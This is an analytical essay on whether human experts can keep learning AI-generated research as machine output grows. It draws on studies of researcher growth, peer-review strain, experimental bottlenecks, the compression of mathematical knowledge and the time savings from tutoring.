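Experts learn more easily partly because they can group details into larger units, which psychologists call chunks. Xie and Alanwar give the traditional estimate that people can hold about seven chunks in mind at once, but many psychologists now think the number is closer to four. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chess position with about 25 pieces for five seconds. A master could put about 16 pieces back in the right places, and a beginner only about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost nearly all of the advantage. Masters do better because they recognise familiar groups of pieces and remember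 each group as one item, not because they have better memories in general.

The same thing happens in mathematics. A pupil who has just learned the proof that there are infinitely many primes has to keep each step in mind separately. Once she knows the proof well, she can think of it as one idea, "build a number that needs a new prime", and has room to think about how to adapt it. Similarly, Radziwiłł's half-page summary of the zeta function argument is probably useful only to people who have already learned what each phrase stands for.

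Cognitive load theory, a branch of research on teaching, treats this as a general limit. *Human Cognitive Architecture as an Intelligent Natural Information Processing System* lists "narrow limits of change" among its principles, meaning that people can absorb only a little unfamiliar material at a time. An expert can learn a long proof quickly if most of it is familiar to her. If an AI system proves something with entirely new ideas, she loses much of that advantage. Her habits may even mislead her, as habit misled the grandmaster who missed AlphaZero's queen sacrifice.

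### Which limits could change

People have a fixed number of hours in a day and no known way to study two things at once. The hours they need per finding depend much more on preparation and teaching. Suppose a perfect explanation of a 25-page manuscript were as long as the manuscript, but so clear that an expert understood every sentence at normal reading speed. The 25 to 200 hours of study would shrink to 42 minutes, an explanation gain of between 36 and 286. If output doubled every year while the number of experts grew by 4% a year, this gain would keep experts from falling behind for only about 5.5 to 8.6 more years. A larger gain would require a shorter explanation or less to learn. How much of this gain AI tutors can deliver is a separate question, but students would still need time to read even with a perfect tutor.

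Preparation can also reduce the hours needed to learn something, but the preparation itself takes time. Someone who studies mathematics for 1,500 hours a year through a four-year degree and a five-year doctorate spends 13,500 hours before she counts as an expert. If output doubled every year, it would be 512 times as large when she finished as when she began. If a field suddenly needed more experts, training them would therefore take years, unless people from neighbouring areas could be retrained.

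Retraining is quicker, but it is worthwhile only if the new area stays much the same for long enough. Suppose a mathematician spends 2,000 hours learning the background of a new area, and this cuts the time she needs to study each finding from 100 hours to 50. After 40 findings, she has saved as much time as she spent preparing. She has then spent 4,000 hours in total, or about two years and eight months of full-time study. If AI systems move on to different ideas before then, she would have spent less time studying the same findings without preparing.

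## How fast machine output grows compared with the number of experts

Better teaching and preparation can help a field keep up with AI, but for how long depends on how fast machine output grows compared with the number of experts. Statisticians have measured growth in the number of researchers fairly well. Estimates of how long machine output takes to double range from two months to five years, mostly because people count different things.

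### The number of researchers

UNESCO counted 7.8 million researchers worldwide in 2013, according to *Counting Researchers* (Ayan, Haak and Ginther, 2021). It counts in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) gives 1,486 researchers per million people for 2023, or about 12 million in a population of 8.1 billion. The number grew by 4.4% a year between 2015 and 2023, which means it doubles in about 16 years. This is close to the 4% a year assumed in the earlier calculations. *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (UN News) gives an older UNESCO figure that is a little lower, with the number of scientists rising 13.7% from 2014 to 2018, or about 3.3% a year.

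The number of researchers is growing faster in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia (5.7% a year) than in Europe and Northern America (2.9%), and each region now has about 41% of the world's researchers. Some of the growth comes from researchers making up a rising share of the workforce, which can't continue forever. OECD (2026) reports that researchers went from 0.8% to 1.1% of employment in the average member country between 2015 and 2024.

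Most of the people the OECD counts as researchers could not study a machine-made proof. The count includes managers and engineers who design or oversee research and development in companies. Worldwide totals are also a poor guide to the size of a single specialty, which may have only a dozen members.

### The estimate that AI research labour grows 25-fold a year

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the growth of human research effort at under 5% a year. By multiplying two trends, it estimates that the number of AI systems companies can run at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year.

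AI systems are getting cheaper to run. When OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in late 2022, it cost $20 per million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04, or 500 times less. The price fell 8-fold per year if the drop took three years, or 15-fold per year if it took the 2.3 years between GPT-3.5's release and MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. They use a tenfold fall per year.

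The other trend is that companies own more chips. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a constant share of it goes to running models rather than training them. As a check, they use AI companies' revenue, which grows two- to threefold a year. A dollar also buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year, which suggests that computing power grows about 2.7-fold. They settle on 2.5-fold. Ten times 2.5 is 25, so the AI workforce would grow 25-fold a year, doubling about every 2.6 months.

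The tenfold figure is the less certain of the two. To support it, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grows about tenfold a year, and that doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. But by one estimate in their footnotes, halving that cost takes four times the training compute. Running costs would then fall only 3.2-fold a year, and the AI workforce would still grow about eightfold a year, doubling every four months.

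*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also claims that AI research effort grows at least 600 times as fast as the number of human researchers. This figure compares yearly percentage increases, 2,400% for AI and 4% for people. The argument about study time depends instead on doubling time. AI research effort doubles in 2.6 months and the number of researchers in 16 years, so by that measure AI effort grows about 75 times as fast.

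The comparison includes extra chips and better methods on the AI side but only headcount on the human side, although human researchers also get faster computers and better software. Critics are right to object to this, but correcting it makes little difference. If better tools made every researcher 10% more productive each year, human research effort would still grow by only about 15% a year.

A more serious objection is that the two trends depend on each other. If methods stopped improving, investors would probably pay for fewer chips, and both factors would shrink. Many technologies also improve quickly at first and then slow, as happened with the cost of reading genomes. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly allow for this. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer make training runs larger, the other trends slow, and AI research effort grows fivefold a year.

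AI's research output can also grow fast while people still do most of the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the big effects only once AI systems contribute about as much as people do. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, cites OpenAI's own measurement that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. But OpenAI calls the measurements preliminary, and an agent workday may achieve much less than a human one.

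### From more labour to more results

More research labour produces more results, but not in proportion. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published evidence that new ideas are becoming harder to find. For decades, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about twenty doublings, the effort needed rose by an average of roughly 15% each time. Bloom and his colleagues found similar declines in agriculture and medicine. They estimated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at a constant rate.

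MacAskill and Moorhouse include this effect in their forecast and call it "fishing out". They also allow for researchers duplicating or hindering one another's work when many work at once. With both effects included, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold in ten years but produces only a little over 300 years' worth of progress, an average pace about 30 times today's.

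This gives a rough doubling time for output. If yearly progress starts at today's level and rises by a constant percentage, it has to double about every 1.9 years to fit a century of progress into a decade, or about every 1.4 years to fit in 300 years of progress. These numbers are only a guide, because a year's worth of technological progress is not a count of results. At these rates, explanations that were ten times better would delay the point at which experts fall behind by about five to seven years, compared with less than nine months if output grew as fast as AI labour.

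### Tokens, documents, claimed results and verified findings

People who say that AI output is exploding may mean the number of tokens AI systems write, documents researchers submit, results claimed, or findings verified. These quantities grow at very different rates.

No public series covers all the tokens that AI systems produce. Google said in May 2025 that its services were processing about 480 trillion tokens a month, roughly 50 times as many as a year earlier, which is a doubling about every two months. But this figure covers only one company and counts input as well as output. More tokens also don't necessarily mean more results.

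The figures for documents are much better. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) collects them from publishers. Submissions to Elsevier rose about 20%, from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and submissions to Springer Nature rose more than 30%, to 3.1 million. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 284,486 in 2025, up 14.3%. For much of the twentieth century, the number of scientific publications grew about 4–6% a year. Some of the recent growth may be double counting, since authors often send a rejected paper to another journal. The publishers' totals also don't separate papers written with AI from the rest. Achim cites an estimate that researchers who adopt language models produce 24% to 89% more manuscripts, depending on the field and the researcher. Each researcher's output jumps only once, so this effect will stop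 adding to growth when nearly everyone has adopted the models.

For claimed results, there is no regular series, and OpenAI's two releases of 2026 are too few to give a doubling time.

There is no series for verified findings across science either, but one small area of mathematics has something close to one. In the degree–diameter problem, mathematicians join points with lines and try to include as many points as possible, while limiting how many lines may meet at a point and how many steps it may take to get from any point to any other. With at most three lines per point and two steps, for example, the maximum is ten points. A computer can check any proposed answer exactly. Mathematicians keep a table of the largest known answers for 126 combinations of the two limits. DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements between January and October 7, 2026, far more than in earlier years. They were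 spread over 80 of the 126 entries, so more than half of the 192 new records had already been replaced by newer ones. DeBardeleben warns that earlier reporting was incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI caused the increase.

| What people count | Best recent figures | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Google's services, about 50-fold in the year to May 2025 | About 2 months |
| Documents | Submissions to two publishers and a preprint server, up 14% to 30% in 2025 | 2.6 to 5.2 years |
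| Claimed results | Two releases by OpenAI in 2026, no regular series | Unknown |
| Verified findings | 192 degree–diameter records in 2026, no series across fields | Unknown |
| Researchers, for comparison | Up 4.4% a year from 2015 to 2023 | About 16 years |

If the findings that people have to learn grew by 20% a year, like submissions to Elsevier, it would take about 16 years for that growth to offset a tenfold gain from better explanations. The argument that no explanation can keep people up to date is therefore much weaker for science as a whole, at 2025 growth rates, than for a field where machines do most of the work.

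Claims and verified findings can also drift apart. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a simple formula for the share of output that a field can check:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × human capacity ÷ human checking needed

Here m is the share of the checking that machines can do, and the formula applies when people don't have time to check all the rest. If m is 0.2 and people have time for half of the rest, machines and people together check 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the output. If output then doubles and human capacity stays the same, the share checked falls to 40%. If machines can do all the checking, the share checked stays at 100% however much output grows. In the degree–diameter problem, verified findings can therefore grow as fast as claims. They can grow nearly as fast in mathematics with formal proofs, but not in a field where people have to judge each paper.

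### The strain on reviewers

Journals already struggle to find reviewers. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Editors therefore needed about 2.3 invitations to get one reviewer to agree in 2018 and about 4.5 in 2024. The decline began before generative AI. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review dropped from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

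These percentages make the situation look worse than it is, because the number of invitations in the submission system more than doubled over about the same period. Reviewers therefore probably accepted as many invitations as before, or slightly more, though they are also turning down a growing number.

Reviewers may be giving each paper less attention, however. Gan found that at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions at about four per paper since 2021. But the reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. Scientists who use AI also have to check its work. In a survey that Achim cites, 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

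In Achim's model, faster research could reduce the amount of verified knowledge. Researchers know how good their own work is, but editors can see only its scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it looks. If a strong researcher needs six months to write an ambitious paper and a weak one needs two years, few weak researchers will bother, so an editor can treat ambition as a sign of quality. If AI lets both write the paper in a week, the editor can no longer use ambition to tell them apart.

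The editor can require even more of a paper before counting it as ambitious, but that makes papers longer and slower to review. She can also stop distinguishing between the two groups, but then reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers. Either way, an hour of reviewing accomplishes less than it used to. In the model, reviewers volunteer because they want to contribute to science, so they respond by reviewing less.

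Achim's main result is that beyond some point, making papers easier to produce no longer increases verified knowledge or the time reviewers give, and may reduce both. This happens even if the editor follows the best possible policy. If editors could observe quality directly, making papers easier to produce would never reduce either. Better screening before review would therefore help, and so would submission fees that rise with a paper's scope.

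The model is theoretical, but one finding that Achim cites fits it well. More sophisticated writing was associated with a better chance of publication among manuscripts written without AI, but with a worse chance among those written with it. If reviewers did withdraw, journals would verify fewer findings. It is less clear that study capacity would fall, because a mathematician who declines to review a weak paper could spend that time studying a good one.

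### Why experiments slow machine output

Much of science depends on experiments, which AI can't speed up as much as it can speed up thinking. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviewed evidence on nine stages of biomedical research, from reading the literature to publishing. It concluded that the AI available at the time could make research about twice as fast, and that future systems might make the cognitive stages up to 100 times faster and the physical work up to 25 times faster.

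Reported gains in speed vary widely. One AI system wrote an encyclopedia-style scientific article in 8 minutes, a task that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. A robotic chemistry system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours, while chemists working by hand needed 120. A protein-engineering project took six months, partly because of shipping delays, but its researchers thought continuous operation could have cut this to one or two weeks.

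Steps that can't go faster soon take up most of a project's time. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 60 for reading, planning, analysis and writing and 40 for laboratory work. The highest speed-ups that Hebenstreit and colleagues consider would make the first 60 weeks 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster. The project would then take 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 weeks and be about 45 times faster overall. But if 20 of the laboratory weeks are spent waiting for mice to age, and nothing can shorten that wait, the project would take 0.6 + 0.8 + 20 = 21.4 weeks and be less than five times faster.

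A speed-up like this also happens only once. When every laboratory has reached its maximum speed, output can grow further only with more laboratories or better experiments. Worldwide spending on research and development grew by 4.9% a year after inflation from 2015 to 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division. If the number of experiments eventually grew at about that rate, machine output in experimental fields would grow only slightly faster than the number of researchers.

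Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and execution of experiments but thought it could greatly speed up writing, reviewing and publishing. If they are right, the number of biomedical papers could grow much faster than the number of findings. All eight saw the time scientists need to adopt new tools as a critical bottleneck, so slow human learning may hold back machine output. Eight people are too few to represent the field, and they were judging systems that didn't exist yet.

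DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly everything a scientist can do on a computer. Ideas, software and analyses would then be plentiful, but there would still be a shortage of time at particle accelerators and telescopes, trustworthy evidence, and people who can take responsibility for decisions. DeBardeleben accepts that such systems would also be good at choosing and checking experiments, but argues that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

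MacAskill and Moorhouse think the need for experiments will slow progress but not prevent a century's worth of it in a decade. AI systems could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and plan the rest very carefully. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories and robots. To allow for physical limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in AI research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold over ten years, and their projections still exceed it. But the tenfold allowance is a guess, and extra thinking can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years to measure survival.

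They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance much faster than medicine. That average matters less to specialists, who have to keep up with their own fields. Cancer researchers might keep up easily while number theorists fall far behind.

### What limits output in each field

The table below separates new claims from verified findings because the limits on each often differ. The entries are judgements based mainly on the work of DeBardeleben, Hebenstreit and colleagues, and MacAskill and Moorhouse.

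| Field | What limits new claims | What limits verified findings | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with formal proofs | Computation | Computation and a little human checking | A program checks the proof, but people still have to check the statement |
| Mathematics with prose proofs only | Computation | Human checking | Experts have to read each proof |
| Algorithm design | Computation | Mostly computation | A program can often score each attempt automatically |
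| Machine-learning research | Computation | Computation and human checking | The experiments run on computers, but people judge what they show |
| Materials science | Computation | Experiment | Chemists have to make and test the predicted materials |
| Laboratory biology | Computation for hypotheses, experiment for data | Experiment | Cells and animals take time to grow |
| Drug development | Computation for candidate drugs | Experiment and human checking | Trials have to wait for effects in patients, and regulators have to approve the drugs |
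| Particle physics and astronomy | Computation for theories, experiment for data | Experiment | Accelerators and telescopes have limited time |

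## Whether more results mean more to learn

Machine-made results often overlap, so the time people need to learn them might grow much more slowly than the number of results. The difference depends on how many new ideas the results contain and how long each idea takes to learn.

### How theories replace facts

The biologist Peter Medawar argued in the 1960s that students have to memorise fewer facts as a science matures, because its general theories imply the particular facts. On this view, a science can grow and become easier to learn at the same time.

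In school arithmetic, for example, pupils learn that 9 divides a number if it divides the sum of the digits, and some learn separate rules for 11 and 37. All of these rules come from one method, which is to look at the remainders of powers of 10. Every power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits of 4,851 add up to 18, so 9 divides it. Powers of 10 are alternately one below and one above a multiple of 11, so the pupil subtracts and adds the digits in turn, starting from the right. For 4,851 this gives 1 − 5 + 8 − 4 = 0, so 11 divides it too. Dividing 1,000 by 37 leaves 1, so for 37 she adds up groups of three digits.

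If each rule takes 15 minutes to memorise and the method takes two hours to learn, a pupil who needs more than eight rules saves time by learning the method. Once she knows it, she doesn't need to learn any more rules in advance, because she can work one out whenever she needs it. If AI systems produced a million theorems like these rules, people would have almost nothing new to study.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that all the mathematics people value can be compressed in a similar way. They start with the notation for numbers. Writing 999 takes 999 tally marks, but only 27 symbols if there are also symbols for ten and a hundred. Definitions and theorems shorten proofs in the same way. To measure this, they took the entries in Mathlib and replaced every term with its definition until only Lean's basic terms were left. The longest entry grew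 to about 10^104 terms. Each layer of definitions and theorems beneath an entry roughly doubled its expanded length. The written entries stayed about the same length however many layers they had, typically 50 to 120 words and symbols.

Mathlib contains only what people chose to put in it, so machine-made proofs might compress less well than Mathlib's. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even AI systems a billion times faster than people would be limited to mathematics that compresses, since they couldn't handle a proof with 10^100 steps either. That is true, but a proof can be far too long for a person and still easy for a computer to handle, such as one with 17 million lines.

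Better writing could also help people reach research level faster. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research debt*, compare getting there to climbing a mountain that every generation makes taller. They think good tutorials and textbooks could make the climb "massively easier", and they call the extra effort a debt that researchers leave when they don't explain their work well. AI systems can add to this debt. The computer scientist Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, complains that an OpenAI proof covers routine preparation at length and then introduces its crucial step deep in the paper, as if it were obvious.

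### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones has found that newcomers reach the frontier later than their predecessors did, so compression and exposition have not fully made up for the growth of knowledge. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) combines the ages of 55,000 inventors with US patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' age at first patent rose by more than half a year per decade. Inventors also switched fields less often and increasingly worked in larger teams. These trends held across a wide range of technologies. Jones's explanation is that inventors who face more knowledge study for longer and specialise more narrowly, and then need colleagues to supply what they haven't learned.

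Nobel prizewinners and other great inventors show the same pattern. Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, finds that their average age at their great achievement rose by six years over the twentieth century. They became less productive when young and did not make up for it later in life.

Other things could have caused these trends. Universities may have added degree requirements, for instance, and cheaper travel and communication make large teams easier to run. The best test I know of comes from pure mathematics. In 2016, Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment.

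Decades of Soviet mathematical results suddenly became available in the West. Research teams then grew more in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest than in other subfields, and researchers there became more specialised. These results therefore seem to have added to what mathematicians had to learn, even though many of their authors were alive to explain them.

Physics provides some support for Medawar. In 2011 Jones and Bruce Weinberg reported that Nobel-winning physicists did their prize-winning work at younger ages while quantum mechanics was emerging, and at older ages again afterwards. A new theory can apparently make enough old knowledge unnecessary that physicists have less to learn for a while.

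Compression must also have greatly limited how much researchers had to learn during the rest of the century. At 4–6% growth a year, the yearly number of publications would multiply by between 50 and 340 in a hundred years, while the age at which people made great achievements rose by only six years. But each researcher was also learning a smaller part of the field, so the six years understate how much the burden grew.

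### Why a short description can take long to understand

Every theorem in Mathlib follows from axioms that fit on a page. A short program could list all valid proofs in order of length and would eventually print a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but this would probably take longer than the stars will last. Someone who has learned only the axioms therefore understands almost no mathematics, even though they have a very compressed description of it.

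In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure of this gap called logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce something from its shortest description. A million zeros have little depth because a computer can print them at once from a short instruction. A million coin tosses also have little depth, because their shortest description is essentially the list itself, which the computer only has to copy. A table of the best move in every chess position is probably very deep. It follows from a page of rules, but every known way to compute it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

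Logical depth measures computing time, and people may find shortcuts that a program would not. But the concept helps explain why the shortest text is rarely the quickest to learn from. A good textbook is longer because it includes intermediate results and examples that the reader would otherwise have to work out.

The layers in Mathlib also take time to learn. The deepest entries depend on a chain of about 300 others. At 50 to 120 words and symbols each, the chain would fit in a short book, but a reader has to learn it in order, and most entries also depend on others outside the chain. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) counts only the layers of definitions that Lean may have to unfold, and finds 7 for the typical definition and 60 for the deepest. The ten deepest all belong to measure theory, the general theory of size and probability. If AI systems keep building on their own results,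 they can lengthen these chains even while each step stays short.

### What mathematicians want from proofs

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that counting theorems does not measure this. Mathematicians want a proof to give them a way of thinking that they can use again.

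Thurston had learned this by proving theorems faster than others could absorb them. As a young man he worked on foliations, a topic in geometry, and built up a backlog of results to write up. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it. Thurston thought interesting questions remained, but his papers assumed background that few readers had, and he had left other mathematicians little to get credit for.

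When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he therefore spent more time explaining the concepts and less time publishing proofs. He sent notes to about 1,200 people, and the subject thrived. He also found that he could explain some parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture, and that the reverse was true for other parts. The right background can make an explanation 30 times quicker, though acquiring it may take years.

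Thurston was partly defending himself, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example of mathematics that relied too much on intuition. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they warn that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Less gifted readers may need the written details he could do without. His experience with foliations is still a useful precedent for machine-made mathematics, because it shows that a flood of correct theorems can drive people out of a subject.

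### Counting the new ideas

Nobody has reliably counted the new ideas in recent machine output. The closest attempt is Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which used an AI model to read 38 of the 372 families in OpenAI's October release. The model usually picked up to three devices from each family, such as a lemma or a construction, and searched the literature for earlier versions. It then graded each device as new, a new combination of known tools, incremental or unclear.

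Xie gives no totals, because many families received mixed grades. By a rough count of the published verdicts, 28 of the 38 families contain something the model graded as new or nearly new, nine contain only new combinations, and one is incremental. If that is roughly right, these families are very different from the divisibility rules, where one idea covers any number of results. But Xie chose the most prominent problems, which probably need more new ideas than the rest. The literature searches were incomplete, and no expert has confirmed the grades.

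Some of Xie's findings suggest that the results can be compressed. Many of the proofs apply an established theorem in a new setting, so a reader who already knows the theorem has less to learn. Xie also reports using a lemma about three-layer circuits from one manuscript to prove a result for circuits with any fixed number of layers. However, the survey found no new foundational theory. That leaves people with one less theory to learn, but the survey also found nothing general enough to cover hundreds of separate devices.

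People also disagree about what counts as a new idea. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field, while an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) said it introduced no genuinely new techniques. Both can be right, since a combination of old ideas may be new to everyone who has to learn it.

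Automatic measures of novelty are still crude. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) argues that counting every theorem missing from Mathlib as new would include trivial theorems and published ones that nobody has formalised. *PriorProof* (Somani, 2026) instead scores how unusual a proof's ingredients are compared with an earlier version of Mathlib. When human raters compared pairs of proofs, the score matched the majority's choice on 53 of 76 pairs (70%), where guessing would match about half.

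### A measurement that could decide

Even a perfect count of ideas would leave out how long each takes to learn. It would be better to measure study time directly. Suppose the total time needed to learn a field grows in proportion to

(number of results)^β

If β is 1, twice as many results take twice as long to learn, as the argument that no explanation can keep people abreast assumes. If β is 0, new results add nothing. In between, study time grows at β times the growth rate of output, so experts can keep up indefinitely only if

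β × g_K ≤ g_N

With the number of experts growing by 4% a year, β would have to be at most 0.06 if output doubles every year, and at most 0.22 if it grows by 20% a year. In the faster case, ten times as many results could add only about 14% to total study time.

The historical figures allow a very rough guess at β. Suppose publications grew 130-fold over the twentieth century and the path to the frontier lengthened from 10 years to 16. If researchers in 2000 covered as much of their field as researchers in 1900 did, β would be about 0.1. With output doubling every year, people would still fall behind, but the share of the necessary study they could do would take about 23 years to halve, compared with 13 months if β were 1. But if each researcher in 2000 covered only a tenth as much of the field as in 1900, the field's total study time rose 16-fold, β is nearly 0.6, and the share would halve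 about every two years.

A field could get a better estimate of β by giving comparable experts sets of 5, 10 or 20 machine-made results from one area and timing how long they need before they can explain and adapt any result drawn at random from their set. If β is 1, the largest set should take four times as long as the smallest. If β is 0.5, it should take twice as long, and if β is 0.06, only about 9% longer. Newcomers should take part as well, because experts already have the background that Jones's inventors took longer and longer to acquire.

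A single experiment of this kind would probably overstate β, because mathematicians often find a unifying definition long after the results it unifies. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on the same results some years later to see how much time better theories had saved. They would also want to know whether AI systems can supply those theories, but *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, says there are no concrete proposals yet for measuring how well AI systems produce useful definitions and frameworks.

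## How much AI tutoring can speed up learning

A good tutor could save mathematicians time right away, while they may wait years for a theory that makes hundreds of machine-made results easier to learn. Studies of well-designed courses and tutors suggest that students can learn set material in a third to three-quarters of the usual time. Hardly anyone has measured how much time tutoring saves experts who are learning new research.

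### The two-sigma claim

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that the average pupil with a tutor did better than about 98% of pupils in an ordinary class. That is a gap of two standard deviations, or "two sigma" (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). People still cite the claim to promote AI tutors. According to Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Sal Khan of Khan Academy launched his Khanmigo software in 2023 with a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

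Later reviews found much smaller effects. The psychologist Kurt VanLehn compared several kinds of tutoring in 2011, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* summarises the results. Human tutors raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations, which means the average tutored student would score higher than about 79% of untutored ones. Software that gave feedback on each step of a solution raised scores almost as much, by 0.76, while software that gave feedback only on final answers raised them by 0.31.

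*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) combined 50 evaluations of tutoring software and found a median gain in test scores of 0.66 standard deviations. Gains were much larger on local tests than on standardised ones, because local tests usually match the lessons more closely.

Bloom's figure was probably so high because his tutored pupils also had to correct their mistakes until they had mastered each unit, while pupils in the ordinary class did not. The tutors were undergraduates training to be teachers, some with only a week's preparation, so exceptional teaching is an unlikely explanation.

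### Why effect size is not a time saving

Researchers usually report the benefit of tutoring as an effect size, which is

(average of the tutored group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The same effect size can represent a small or a large saving of time, depending on how quickly an ordinary class improves. Suppose a tutored class averages 78 on a test, an ordinary class averages 70, and the standard deviation is 10, which gives an effect size of 0.8. The ordinary class needs one more week to reach 78 if it is improving by 8 points a week, but eight more weeks if it is improving by 1 point a week.

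An effect size also depends on how much the students' scores vary. If the scores had a standard deviation of 5, the same 8 points would give an effect size of 1.6, but the tutoring would have saved no more time. To find the explanation gain, researchers have to compare how many hours each group needs to reach the same standard.

### Studies that measured time

In the mid-1980s, the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues timed beginners learning the programming language Lisp. Students who worked alone took 26.5 hours to finish the material, those with a computer tutor took 15, and those with a human tutor took 11.4. The three groups did about equally well on a test. The computer tutor therefore made learning 1.8 times as fast, and the human tutor 2.3 times. The trial was small, and *Meta-Evaluation of Four Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Shute, 1991) noted that few controlled studies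 had compared such software with ordinary teaching.

The most detailed record of study time comes from an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon. In spring 2007, 68 students volunteered for a faster version of the course (Lovett, Meyer and Thille 2008, *The Open Learning Initiative*). The researchers randomly chose 22 of them to take it, and 42 of the others took the ordinary course as a comparison group. The faster course lasted 8 weeks instead of 15, with two 50-minute classes a week instead of four. Students learned most of the material from a website that gave hints and feedback on every exercise. The instructor saw which topics they had struggled with and used the classes to work on those.

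Both groups did about equally well in the exams. On a separate test of statistical reasoning, the accelerated students improved from 55% to 73%, and the ordinary students only from 50% to 53%. But 11 of the 40 ordinary students who took this test did worse at the end of the course than at the start, and one lost 35 percentage points. Some of them may not have been trying, so the exam results are better evidence.

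Lovett and colleagues conclude that the accelerated students learned the material in half the time. The saving in hours may have been larger. Surveys of 33 students suggested that both groups studied for well under three hours a week outside class. At 2.5 hours a week, the accelerated students would have spent about 33 hours on the whole course and the others about 88, or 2.6 times as long. But about two-thirds of the saving came from attending fewer classes, and time spent studying outside class fell by a factor of 1.9. The second figure is more relevant to a mathematician who reads a manuscript alone, since that involves no classes.

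The same group later repeated the experiment with more students and an instructor new to the software, and students again needed about half the time. *Open Learning Initiative (OLI)*, a US government evidence review by the Institute of Education Sciences, lists three studies that met its standards, with 795 students in all. In the largest, the economist William Bowen and his colleagues used the statistics website at public universities without shortening the semester. The saving was smaller: students learned about as much as in ordinary classes in roughly a quarter less time, an explanation gain of 1.3.

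DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a more ambitious system to train Navy computer technicians. Fletcher and Casebeer (2014), in *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise*, report that new sailors who spent 16 weeks with this Digital Tutor did better than sailors with 35 weeks of classroom training. The difference was as large as three standard deviations on some measures of knowledge and troubleshooting. Fletcher (2018) reports that the tutor's graduates also outperformed technicians with an average of nine years' experience. Each group had only about a dozen sailors.

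The Digital Tutor was at least 2.2 times as fast as the classroom, measured in weeks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *DARPA Digital Tutor* wonders if its builders taught to the test, since they presumably knew how the Navy would examine the sailors. But the examiners gave the sailors working naval computer systems, and answers to a practical test like that are harder to memorise than answers to a written quiz. Even if the test was fair, it covered only one job, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the sailors could learn a different one.

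In 2025 Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at Harvard published a trial of an AI tutor with 194 physics students. Each student learned one topic from the tutor at home and another in an hour-long class built around solving problems. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor. Median scores rose from 2.75 points before the lesson to 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class. If students gained points at a steady rate, they would have reached 3.5 with the tutor after 21 minutes, 2.9 times as fast as in class.

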